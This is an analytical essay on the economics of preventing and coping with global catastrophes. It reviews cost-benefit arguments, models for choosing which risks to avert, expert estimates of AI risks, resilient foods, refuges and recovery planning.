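The weakest input is the estimate of how much the measures would cut the risk. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that match what we know of ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, a cut of at least 0.1 percentage points. They don't derive this figure from evidence about each measure. On the cautious inputs, the spending breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 percentage points, so a modest overestimate would be enough to reverse the conclusion.

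The programme's benefit is calculated from the absolute cut in risk, so the total risk affects only whether that cut is believable. If the decade's risk is 1.85%, the programme needs to remove about a thirtieth of it to break even. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high, it needs to remove a third, which is a lot to expect from any set of policies.

Critics can question each of Ord's estimates. Shulman and Thornley assume that every full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people, although Shulman thinks a severe nuclear winter is less likely than some researchers do. Leaving out nuclear war would lower the decade's risk only to about 1.35%. The AI estimate makes a bigger difference. Ord's 10% combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe if it arrives. The 50% now looks too low because AI has progressed so quickly since 2020,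 but the 20% is still a matter of judgement.

A single ratio for the whole programme also hides large differences within it. In their breakdown, which adds up to about $320 billion, some $300 billion goes to defence against pandemics and at most $10 billion each to AI and nuclear risk, but engineered pandemics make up about a sixth of the risk. On the cautious inputs, the pandemic measures would have to remove about 15% of the decade's risk from engineered diseases to pay for themselves, while the AI measures would have to remove less than 0.2% of the risk from AI. This calculation doesn't show that spending $10 billion would reduce the risk from AI.

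Shulman and Thornley have a separate argument for the pandemic measures. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. This argument is stronger than the one about global catastrophe because it relies on an event that has happened.

Another problem is that, if the value of a statistical life is $7 million, 330 million Americans would be worth over $2,300 trillion, far more than the country could pay. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, point out that the measure describes what people would pay for a small change in risk, not to avoid certain death, and that adding it up over a whole population may not make sense. But Shulman and Thornley apply it to a small change, a cut of about 0.055 percentage points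 in each person's risk of dying. The benefit is then worth about $3,850 per American before discounting, for a cost of about $1,200 spread over ten years. Many people would probably accept that trade if they believed the cut was real.

The argument also works best for a large, rich country. A country with a fifth of America's population would get a fifth of the benefit, or about $129 billion using the cautious inputs, and couldn't justify paying $400 billion alone. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost, which would make even more expensive measures worthwhile, but this depends on cooperation that has often been missing.

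Cost-benefit analysis supports refuges much less, because they would save hardly any of the people who pay for them. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as citizens want to pay for them on moral grounds, though $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

### Why risks cannot be ranked one at a time

Averting one catastrophe changes the value of averting the next, so it can be a mistake to work out each one's benefit and cost separately and begin with the best ratio.

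In an example with made-up figures, Shulman and Thornley suppose a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and an observatory would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but whichever is added second would remove only 0.25, so adding up their separate benefits would overstate what they achieve together.

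Catastrophes are also connected through money, even when they are otherwise unrelated. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to eliminate the danger. Consumption here means everything people buy and use.

In their simplest example, consumption is 1 today. Two catastrophes are certain to strike later unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Welfare in each period is −1/C, where C is consumption, so a loss hurts more when people are already poor. If society averts neither, consumption falls to a quarter, and total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. Averting one would raise welfare to −1 − 2 = −3 if it cost nothing. Society would give up as much as 40% of consumption in both periods to avert one, since that would bring welfare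 back down to −3/0.6 = −5.

Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption in both periods. The benefit of averting each one is 40%, so both would pass a cost-benefit test if considered separately.

| Catastrophes averted | Welfare before paying | Welfare after paying |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −5 | −5 |
| One | −3 | −4.62 |
| Both | −2 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to avert only one catastrophe. After giving up 35% of its consumption to avert the first, society would find a second sacrifice more painful, and the second catastrophe would do less damage once the first was averted. If society had faced only one catastrophe, it would have given up just 33% to avert it, so the presence of a second makes averting the first more valuable.

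Their full model replaces the two certain events with several types of catastrophe that strike at random, can happen more than once, and reduce consumption by varying amounts. Risk aversion, written η, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The welfare formula −1/C corresponds to η = 2. For a catastrophe that society would pay a share w to avert, at a cost of a share τ, they define:

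- benefit B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1
- cost K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Society should then choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest score:

score = (1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

When society averts more than one catastrophe, the benefits add but the costs multiply. Once society has decided to avert catastrophe 1, it should avert catastrophe 2 only if the ratio of benefit to cost for the second, B₂/K₂, is greater than 1 + B₁. A large benefit from averting the first therefore raises the standard that the second must meet.

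In another example, averting catastrophe 1 has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5. Averting catastrophes 2 and 3 has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25 each.

| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 2 only | 1.28 |
| 1 only | 1.33 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.37 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.39 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.41 |

Catastrophe 1 is the best choice if society can avert only one, but it isn't in the best set to avert. Someone who began with it and then added the next best would never reach that set. With many catastrophes, the only general method is to check every combination.

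Martin and Pindyck also tried the model on seven real dangers, using figures that they call rough. The benefit of averting each one exceeds its cost:

| Danger | Events per year | Average loss | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay (η = 2) | Avert if η = 2? | Avert if η = 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe virus | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | No | Yes |
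| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | No |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | No |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | No | No |

With greater risk aversion, the rare but severe climate catastrophe replaces bioterrorism and storms among the catastrophes to avert. The table is not a guide to real policy, because the cost and frequency of bioterrorism are largely guesses, but it shows that a choice can depend as much on a value judgement as on facts about the dangers.

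The model measures losses in consumption, so it has to convert deaths into an equivalent loss. In their 2020 paper, Martin and Pindyck value a life at seven times a person's lifetime consumption. With η = 2, an event that kills 5% of people is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. The simple scoring rule also stops working, so *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017), an earlier draft of that paper, calculates the welfare from each combination directly. In an example with a deadly virus and nuclear terrorism, each costing 5% of consumption to avert, it was usually best to avert both. With a life valued at only three times lifetime consumption and η = 4, it was best to avert nuclear terrorism alone.

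These effects are large only when the costs are large. The programme that Shulman and Thornley propose would cost about $40 billion a year, a fraction of 1% of American consumption, so paying for it would hardly make anyone feel poorer. A research team's budget is smaller still, so the team should worry about crowding out much less when it chooses its next project than when it recommends something as large as rebuilding the world's energy system.

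#### When averting one makes the next more valuable

The opposite is true of extinction. Suppose humanity faces two independent extinction risks, each with a 50% chance of occurring. The chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Removing one risk raises that chance to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points. Removing the other then raises it to 100%, a gain of 50 percentage points. The second removal does twice as much good because no other risk remains that could kill the people it saves.

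It can therefore be worth averting several catastrophes together even when averting any one of them alone is not. Suppose that removing either risk costs as much as society thinks a 30-point gain in survival is worth. Removing one isn't worthwhile, because it gains 25 points at a cost of 30, but removing both is, because it gains 75 points at a cost of 60. This can't happen in Martin and Pindyck's model. They prove that if a project's cost is at least as great as its benefit on its own, society should never include it in any group.

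At more realistic levels of risk, the effect is small. With Ord's three estimates, removing the 10% risk from AI would raise the chance of getting through the century without any of the catastrophes by 9.2 percentage points, compared with 10 if AI were the only risk. A team can usually ignore a difference of that size, because its risk estimates are much less precise.

Links between the risks can matter more. Forethought's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risk*, a list of open research questions, notes that averting an extinction risk is worth less when that risk is correlated with others. Suppose the two 50% risks always occur together, perhaps because both result from the same breakdown in relations between governments. Removing only one would achieve nothing. If instead exactly one were certain to occur, removing either would raise the chance of survival from zero to 50%. Forethought also asks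 what sort of world each measure saves. A world that narrowly avoids a nuclear war may still be prone to one, whereas nothing need be unusual about a world that narrowly escapes an asteroid.

### If the danger continues

The philosopher David Thorstad applies similar reasoning to later centuries in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Many people who want to prioritise existential risk believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second, because if humanity survives this century's dangers, it will probably succumb to a later one.

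In the simplest version of the argument, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives is equally valuable. The expected number of centuries survived is (1 − r)/r. Removing all of this century's risk raises it to 1/r, a gain of one century. If r is 20%, the expected number rises from 4 to 5, and if r is 1%, it rises from 99 to 100. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth the same to a pessimist, who thinks r is high, as to an optimist, who thinks it is low.

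The comparison is worse for the pessimist when a project removes a fixed amount of risk. If r is the risk per century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains 0.01/r centuries, which is one century if r is 1% and a twentieth of a century if r is 20%.

The usual reply is that the danger may be temporary. On this view, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, and will be much safer if it gets through the present period. The next table uses invented figures, with a risk of 20% per century while the danger lasts and 0.1% afterwards:

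| How long the danger lasts | Expected centuries survived | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Forever | 4 | 1 |
| 20 centuries | 15 | 4 |
| 10 centuries | 111 | 28 |
| 1 century | 800 | 200 |

The reply succeeds if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad accepts this but doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect that outcome. Settling other planets, for example, would protect people from an asteroid, but perhaps not from a hostile AI system that could follow them. Supporters can answer that a well-designed AI system might help keep the risk low. Neither side has much evidence about the next thousand years, so a team should be wary of any project whose value depends entirely on one row of this table.

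Thorstad's argument favours measures that last. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity survives 4 more centuries on average. Halving the risk for this century alone raises that to 4.5, while halving it in every century raises it to 9. A rule that governments keep, or a design that engineers go on using, may therefore be worth much more than an equally large but temporary cut in risk. This does not affect Shulman and Thornley's case, which is based only on the next decade and mostly on people already alive.

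### What experts expect prevention to leave behind

Even a good prevention programme will leave some risk. For AI, the most detailed recent estimates of how much would remain come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's anonymous reasons. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

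The study covered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and again assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

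If nothing changed, the average chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic efforts it fell for every risk, but never below 5%. It stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. Some of the larger changes were:

| Risk | Carrying on as now | With pragmatic efforts |
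|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI with goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Catastrophic" here has a much lower threshold than in most work on global catastrophic risk. More than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or severe damage to something like democracy would qualify. By the estimate Shulman and Thornley use, COVID-19 cost the United States alone about 160 times the $100 billion threshold. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in tournaments put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at only 0.01–0.35%. The 5% floor is therefore not a reason to expect a global catastrophe.

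Combining the 24 figures into a chance that at least one catastrophe will happen would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap. For instance, an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon would fit both of the first two rows. The combined chance would be about 71% if each risk had a 5% chance and all were independent, but the overlap rules out that calculation. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against reading their results that way.

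The averages also don't show how much participants disagreed, which they did most about how likely the worst outcomes were. If nine experts say 0% and a tenth says 50%, the average is 5%, which none of them believes. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than the best general forecasters do. The description of "pragmatic" efforts was deliberately short, so participants may have pictured different things, from a few more safety tests to a new treaty.

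A study like this can show what informed people believe, how far they agree and why. It can also show where they expect prevention to help most, although the biggest reductions they expected were mostly for risks that started high and so had further to fall. It can't show how often such harms will happen, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost. A small team could describe one specific measure to a dozen specialists and ask how much of a single risk would remain once it was in place.

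## What research on coping contributes

Most research on global catastrophes is about preventing them. Baum (2018) suggests this is because the people who study them tend to come from disciplines that pay little attention to resilience, and because it would plainly be better if the catastrophes never happened. But prevention can fail, and survivors would then need food, somewhere safe to live and a way to rebuild, all of which researchers have studied.

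### Feeding people when the sun is blocked

Smoke from a full-scale nuclear war could block the sun for five to ten years, but the world stores only enough food for about half a year. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that about 90% of the people who survived the war would die if the darkness lasted five years. The estimate assumes that countries keep trading but give no food aid.

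Food from elsewhere can end a local famine, but a global famine leaves no outside source of food. Baum and colleagues (2015) compare three other options. Stockpiles are versatile but expensive. Farming is efficient, but in some catastrophes crops would grow badly or not at all. Foods that don't depend on sunlight cost little before a catastrophe, but producers would have to increase production very quickly afterwards. Denkenberger and colleagues add that quickly stockpiling five years' worth of food would leave millions more people malnourished now.

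They call the third option resilient foods. These include mushrooms, sugar from plant fibre, bacteria fed on natural gas or hydrogen, seaweed, and crops grown in simple greenhouses in the tropics. By their estimate, these foods could supply everyone's calories several times over. The harder problem is producing them soon enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has six months of food in store and its farms still produce 30% of what people need. The stores could cover the other 70% for 6/0.7 months, or between eight and nine, and the new foods would have to take over by then. Rationing and eating grain now fed to animals would extend that time.

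Researchers can estimate how fast each food could expand, what it would cost, and whether people could stay healthy on it. Some of this work needs no laboratory. For example, companies already grow gas-fed bacteria as fish feed, and a small team could plan how to convert their factories to make food for people. It would be even cheaper to work out how to reach the right officials in the first weeks of a catastrophe, which matters because a leader who has never heard of these foods will not order anyone to produce them.

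In a study described in the University of Canterbury's *Seaweed as sustenance in post nuclear world*, researchers used results from a climate model in which cropland cools by more than 10°C for years. They concluded that larger seaweed farms could prevent a global famine. There is less evidence from outside computer models. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, an overview that draws on work from 2025, still lists pilot-scale field trials under nuclear winter conditions as a next step.

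A much smaller shortage, such as a 10% fall in world harvests, could also kill many people. People could make up the difference by wasting less food and using less grain for animals and fuel, but Denkenberger and colleagues expect that prices would rise too far for the poorest to buy food. They cite an estimate of 500 million deaths.

### Refuges

A refuge is a place built to keep a small group alive through a catastrophe that might kill everyone else. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, argues for refuges because they could work against dangers nobody has foreseen. Engineers know that a complicated system can fail in ways they haven't imagined, so they add barriers that help whatever the cause, such as lifeboats.

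Jebari's refuge would be underground, far from cities, and home to about 150 people of fertile age. They would live there for roughly a year before others replaced them, and newcomers would spend a few weeks in quarantine. People would have to occupy it all the time, because someone fleeing to an empty shelter might bring a disease that had not yet caused symptoms. It would need a small nuclear reactor, indoor farms, fish tanks, and supplies for at least a few decades.

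Jebari uses an Ohio-class submarine, which carries 155 people and costs $2 billion, as a guide to the cost of a refuge. Even at ten times that price, a refuge would be far cheaper than a Moon colony for 80 people, which Jebari estimates would cost $700 billion to build and $150 billion a year to run. Refuges look good in this comparison partly because a Moon colony is so expensive. A team would do better to compare refuges with food research or disease surveillance.

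Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, is much less hopeful. A refuge is worth building only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could. Beckstead reviewed the catastrophes other writers had proposed and found few that would meet the last two conditions. A hostile AI system would probably destroy the refuge too. Earthquakes and hurricanes would leave too many survivors for a refuge to matter. Environmental damage from a nearby supernova would outlast the refuge's supplies.

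The world also has refuges that nobody designed as such. Switzerland has bunker space for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. American nuclear submarines carry over 100 people each and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology, and a catastrophe would be unlikely to kill all of them while sparing a purpose-built refuge. These groups are imperfect substitutes, since submarine crews have been mostly male and isolated peoples might never rebuild an industrial society.

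Beckstead thinks refuges might help in a few cases. If an engineered disease spared only isolated peoples and people in refuges, those in refuges would be more likely to rebuild advanced technology. In a famine, people in a secret, well-stocked refuge might avoid the fighting over food. After a social collapse, a refuge might hold the only group with enough skills, supplies and organisation in one place. Even so, Beckstead guesses that ordinary work on biosecurity, nuclear security or emergency food would do more good.

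Refuges might still help with Jebari's unforeseen dangers, but Beckstead replies that if they would help with hardly any of the known catastrophes, they probably wouldn't help with unknown ones either. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because the known catastrophes are the ones people found easiest to imagine, and the rest may be different.

Later work has looked for better or cheaper designs. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* favours refuges that need nothing from the Earth's surface, and examines how to make food chemically and get rid of waste heat. *Islands as refuges* counts converted nuclear submarines among the most cost-effective options. An engineered disease is one of Beckstead's more plausible cases, and isolation matters more against a disease than thick walls do. A small team might therefore learn more by studying quarantine on a remote island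 than by designing a bunker.

### Recovery after a collapse

Many more people might survive a catastrophe than a refuge could hold, but without trade, electricity or a working government. Maher and Baum (2013), in *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, expect these survivors to live in small, isolated communities that would have to rebuild on their own. The paper's method is to list the environmental and social pressures a particular catastrophe would put on such a community, then look for preparations that would relieve each one.

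If a catastrophe fills the air with dust, the main environmental pressure is crop failure. Maher and Baum suggest food stores in places where people are likely to survive, such as the highlands of the equatorial Andes. They also suggest schools, libraries and stores of knowledge that could withstand the catastrophe, because the social pressures include the loss of institutions and knowledge. Researchers could learn from present-day subsistence farmers, early human societies and places that have been through local disasters.

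This research is still at an early stage. Stumpf-Biró, Frentz and colleagues (2026) point out that existing disaster psychology assumes stable institutions and an organised recovery. They propose a framework for how people's ability to function would decline over four stages of a collapse. Researchers can use such a framework to decide what to study, but they can't test it on a real global collapse.

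How much this matters depends on whether civilisation would recover anyway. In a post for Open Philanthropy (a funder now called Coefficient Giving), Beckstead argues that catastrophes killing hundreds of millions of people threaten the long-term future about as much as extinction events do, with AI as a possible exception. He contrasts this with another view held by people who care mainly about the long-term future, that humanity would recover from anything short of extinction, so only preventing extinction is worth much effort.

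The argument depends on the product of two probabilities, that of a catastrophe and that of civilisation failing to recover from it. Suppose, using invented figures, that this century has a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions and a 0.2% chance of one that kills everyone. If civilisation has a 2% chance of failing to recover from the smaller catastrophe, the two threaten the long-term future equally, since 10% × 2% is 0.2%. If that chance is 10%, the smaller catastrophe is five times as great a threat as the larger one, and if it is 0.1%, a twentieth as great.

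Nobody knows which figure is right. Beckstead thinks recovery is much more likely than not, but sees little basis for confidence. Historians disagree about why the Industrial Revolution happened. Among those Beckstead consulted, David Christian thought some form of industrialisation was bound to come once people could pass on enough knowledge, while Joel Mokyr thought it needed an unusual scientific culture that arose only in Europe. The Black Death killed a large share of humanity without stopping later progress, but it came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so it shows little about what could interrupt that progress now.

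A catastrophe might kill the people who know how to do research, or help an authoritarian government dominate the world. It might also make people safer by serving as a warning, or by delaying dangerous technology until societies are wiser. Beckstead thinks the harmful effects outweigh the helpful ones, but admits that this is hard to justify formally.

When recovery is more doubtful, a team can do more to protect the long-term future by helping to feed billions of people and keep their institutions going. The case for refuges is then weaker by comparison.

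### Resilient foods compared with AI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues compared spending on resilient foods with spending on AI safety, which many people who study existential risk consider a top priority. They measured both by the share of humanity's long-term potential that each dollar would preserve. Because the inputs are uncertain, they gave each one a range of values and used a computer to draw 32,000 combinations from those ranges.

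The food half of the model covers two kinds of catastrophe: a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and a sudden 10% fall in world food production. There are two versions. One uses a survey of risk researchers for several inputs, and Denkenberger chose the rest. Sandberg chose the inputs for the other. The average values were roughly these:

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
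|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| How long the work stays useful | 20 years | 75 years |
| Yearly chance of the nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Yearly chance of the 10% shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-term potential lost in the war | 42% | 7% |
| Long-term potential lost in the shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the war's long-term harm that the work prevents | 30% | 20% |
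| Share of the shortfall's long-term harm that the work prevents | 30% | 30% |

In Sandberg's version, multiplying the averages for the food half gives 0.005 × 75 × 0.07 × 0.2 for the war, so $40 million preserves about 0.5% of humanity's long-term potential. The shortfall adds almost nothing. In the survey version, the shortfall matters about as much as the war, because the respondents estimated its lasting harm at over 400 times Sandberg's figure. How much lasting harm it would do is Beckstead's question about recovery, and these experts disagreed widely about it.

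The AI half of the model starts with an average loss of about 5% of humanity's potential from AI over the next century. It assumes that about 500 people will be working on AI safety when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their total work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. One extra researcher would therefore avert 3%/500, or 0.006%. The model multiplies this by 1.4, because the first extra researchers achieve more than later ones, and by 2.3, because each newcomer attracts others. A career that costs $6 million would therefore avert about 0.02% of the AI risk.

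These products only show how the parts fit together. The published results come from the full simulation, in which a few extreme draws can move an average a long way. They compare resilient foods with AI safety after $3 billion of spending on the latter:

| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Survey version: times as effective | Survey version: chance of being better | Sandberg's version: times as effective | Sandberg's version: chance of being better |
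|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| The average dollar of about $100 million | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

The percentages describe only the uncertainty inside the model. Denkenberger and colleagues say they have larger doubts about the model itself and about anyone's ability to predict the distant future, and that these doubts greatly reduce their confidence.

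They also tested how many inputs would have to be wrong to reverse the result. The survey version favoured AI safety instead when they set three inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges, and Sandberg's version did when they set five. But they ran this test on the next dollar, where resilient foods start with a lead of 100 or 400 times. At the 100 millionth dollar the lead is only four or six times, and much smaller errors would remove it. The figures for the next dollar also assume logarithmic returns when almost nothing has been spent, which is where that assumption is weakest.

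All four researchers have ties to work on resilient foods, although two have also published on AI safety. Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which does this research and would be an obvious recipient of new funding. ALLFED ran the survey, and only 8 of the 32 people who received it replied. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, and two co-wrote the paper. The paper acknowledges that this could bias the answers towards resilient foods.

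Three specialists reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, and scored it 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The harshest reviewer objected that the model doesn't discount future costs or benefits and never compares either option with doing nothing, so resilient foods could look good merely because the case for AI safety was poor. The same reviewer called the cost estimate "prima facie absurd" for such a large benefit, since it seems to assume that factories and transport will be ready to make and deliver the food after a nuclear war. The researchers agreed that their estimate was probably too low. In Sandberg's version of the model, the cost could rise about tenfold, to $400 million, before the average dollar spent on resilient foods did no more good than a dollar spent on AI safety.

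The AI inputs are out of date. The paper was written when GPT-3 was a recent example of general AI, and it puts spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year. Its average total for existential risk matches Ord's estimate of about one in six, but its 5% for AI is half of Ord's 10%. The paper also accepts that advanced AI would end the usefulness of the food work, either by destroying humanity or by providing far better ways to cope. If, for illustration, this happened after 15 years instead of 75, resilient foods would be worth a fifth as much. If the AI risk were also 10%, AI safety would be worth twice as much, and the tenfold lead that the average dollar spent on resilient foods has in Sandberg's version would disappear. However, spending on AI safety has grown since the paper was written, which favors resilient foods because it lowers the value of the next dollar spent on AI safety.

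The model therefore gives a good reason to fund the first few million dollars of food research, where the estimated lead is largest. It gives much less reason to move money from AI safety to a $100 million food programme, and the researchers told The Unjournal that they never meant to encourage that.

### What other estimates found

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which looks for promising causes for donors, made a more independent estimate in 2024. It put the yearly chance of an event that cools the land by at least 1°C at about 1 in 400, mostly because of volcanoes. In its estimate, most of the expected harm came from cooling of 1–4°C. Ordinary farming still works in that range, so people could prevent much of the famine by keeping trade open, wasting less food and eating crops meant for animals.

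CEARCH therefore recommends giving priority to persuading governments to plan for such a famine, rather than to more research on new foods. It estimates that a campaign costing about $1 million would save 6,000 lives on average, or one for about every $170. It rates this as about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical charity recommended by GiveWell, which looks for charities that save lives cheaply. The experts it consulted gave two people working for five years a 25% chance of achieving a major policy change in one country. However, the estimate of what such a policy would achieve in a real famine rests on very little evidence.

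ALLFED objected that CEARCH had underrated research, since campaigners need to know what to ask for. It also argued that new foods could matter even in a mild crisis, because a 1% fall in food output raises prices by about 7%. CEARCH agreed that research is needed as a foundation, but said it was advising only on where the next dollar should go. A national plan for sharing out food may be a better project for a research team than another new food.

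They also disagreed about how likely nuclear war is. CEARCH put the yearly chance of a war with at least 100 nuclear explosions involving the United States, Russia or China at 0.1%, about a fifth of the figure that Denkenberger and colleagues used for a full-scale war. The amount of soot matters even more. Under a more pessimistic soot assumption, the cooling at the 75th percentile of CEARCH's simulations rose from 0.66°C to 3°C. Climate research could do more to settle this dispute than refining the cost model.

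An earlier study, CEARCH's *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, estimated that a pilot project for a single resilient food would be on average about 14 times as cost-effective as a top GiveWell charity, but with a 53% chance of being less cost-effective than one. The average was high because of a small chance of a very large benefit. One commenter combined the report's estimates of nuclear risk in a different way and got a multiple of about 2.5 instead of 14.

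*Speedrun demonstrate the ability to rapidly scale food*, a quick analysis that its author calls extremely rough, estimates that such pilots would cost about $260 million (range $2.2 million to $2.7 billion) for each 0.01% cut in existential risk. Even the pessimistic end of Sandberg's version implies that $260 million would preserve about 0.8% of humanity's potential, roughly 80 times as much. The two figures measure slightly different things, but a gap that large is a reason to treat all of these estimates as rough guides to whether a subject deserves a pilot study.

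### Preparing early or paying afterwards

Ordinary disasters happen often enough to provide better data. Bharadwaj, Karthikeyan and Chaliha (2025), in *Climate resilience through social protection*, studied severe climate shocks in eight countries in Africa and Asia for the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED). Using 62 years of data, they estimated that a shock of a size expected once in 20 years would cause total losses of $21.4 billion, including dead livestock, lost work, damaged buildings and medical costs. Gulf Today's *India needs early investments in climate resilience* (2025) reports that they also used an index to compare each country's policies and systems for protecting people.

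They then estimated how far four kinds of spending would reduce the losses. IIED's *New study shows early investment in social protection beats aid payments* gives the averages:

| Kind of spending | Share of losses remaining | Return on each $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing social protection | 98% | $0.23 |
| Humanitarian aid after the disaster | 59% | $0.83 |
| Cash or food shortly before the disaster | 42% | $2.06 |
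| Early investment in stronger homes, infrastructure and services | 27% | $5.17 |

IIED also says that early investment could offset the whole $21.4 billion for $4.1 billion, compared with $25.8 billion for humanitarian aid. These figures are the losses divided by the return on each dollar. They assume that every dollar returns as much as the first, and they are hard to reconcile with the finding that early investment still leaves 27% of the losses. The returns per dollar are more useful, though they come from modelling, and the $5.17 return includes development gains as well as avoided losses.

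A study of real payments also supports this. *The importance of being early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2024) examined cash that households in Bangladesh received about five days before a forecast flood peaked. The money improved their welfare during the flood and three months later, and they lost fewer of their belongings. Paying them early depended on a forecast, and few global catastrophes would come with such clear warning.

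All four kinds of spending are forms of coping. A stronger house, for example, helps people withstand a cyclone but doesn't stop it. Because the studies compare coping early with coping late, a team can't use them to decide whether to avert a catastrophe or prepare for it. People sometimes cite results like these as evidence that prevention is worth the money, but the studies didn't test spending on averting catastrophes.

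Rarity also makes it hard to apply these returns to global catastrophes. Suppose a dollar of preparation would avoid $100 of losses if a disaster struck while the preparation lasted. If the chance of a disaster in that time is 1 in 20, the average return is $5. If it is 1 in 400, the average return is 25 cents, and the preparation would have to avoid $400 of losses to break even. A global catastrophe would cause far greater losses than more common disasters, but nobody has 62 years of data on how well preparations for one would work.

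The case for preparing early is stronger for a global harvest failure than for a flood. A government that did nothing before a flood can still buy food abroad or appeal for aid afterwards, but after a global harvest failure it might find no food to buy at any price.

### Measures that work against many risks

When a team compares measures risk by risk, a general-purpose one, such as a plan for sharing out food, can look worse than it is next to a specialised one. Suppose four known risks have expected losses of 10, 5, 3 and 2. A food plan that cuts each loss by 20% saves 4. A specialised measure that halves the largest loss saves 5 and so seems the better choice.

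If risks that nobody has identified add an expected loss of 6, and the food plan cuts that by 20% as well, the plan saves 5.2 in total, more than the specialised measure. The two save the same amount when the unidentified losses are 5, a quarter of the known losses. Similarly, in Barrett's comparison of asteroid tracking with a world food stockpile, the stockpile usually came out ahead only when nuclear war was included.

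Nobody can measure unidentified risks, so a supporter of almost any general-purpose measure can choose a figure for them that is high enough to justify it. It helps to work out the break-even figure first and then ask whether it is believable. The team should also ask whether the measure would work as well against unknown risks as against known ones. If the food plan cut the unidentified losses by only 10%, it would save 4.6 and lose again. Humanity's long survival limits how large an unknown natural extinction risk can be, so if unknown extinction risks are high, they would have to come mostly from new technology, and stored grain might do little against those.

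Some catastrophes would defeat any general-purpose measure. A burst of radiation that made the whole planet uninhabitable would kill people however much food they had. A hostile person or AI system could study the defences and find a way around them. If a country's plan for epidemics relied on one drug, for example, an attacker could look for a germ that resists it. Defences against an adversary therefore need continual testing and revision, unlike a store of grain for a volcanic winter.

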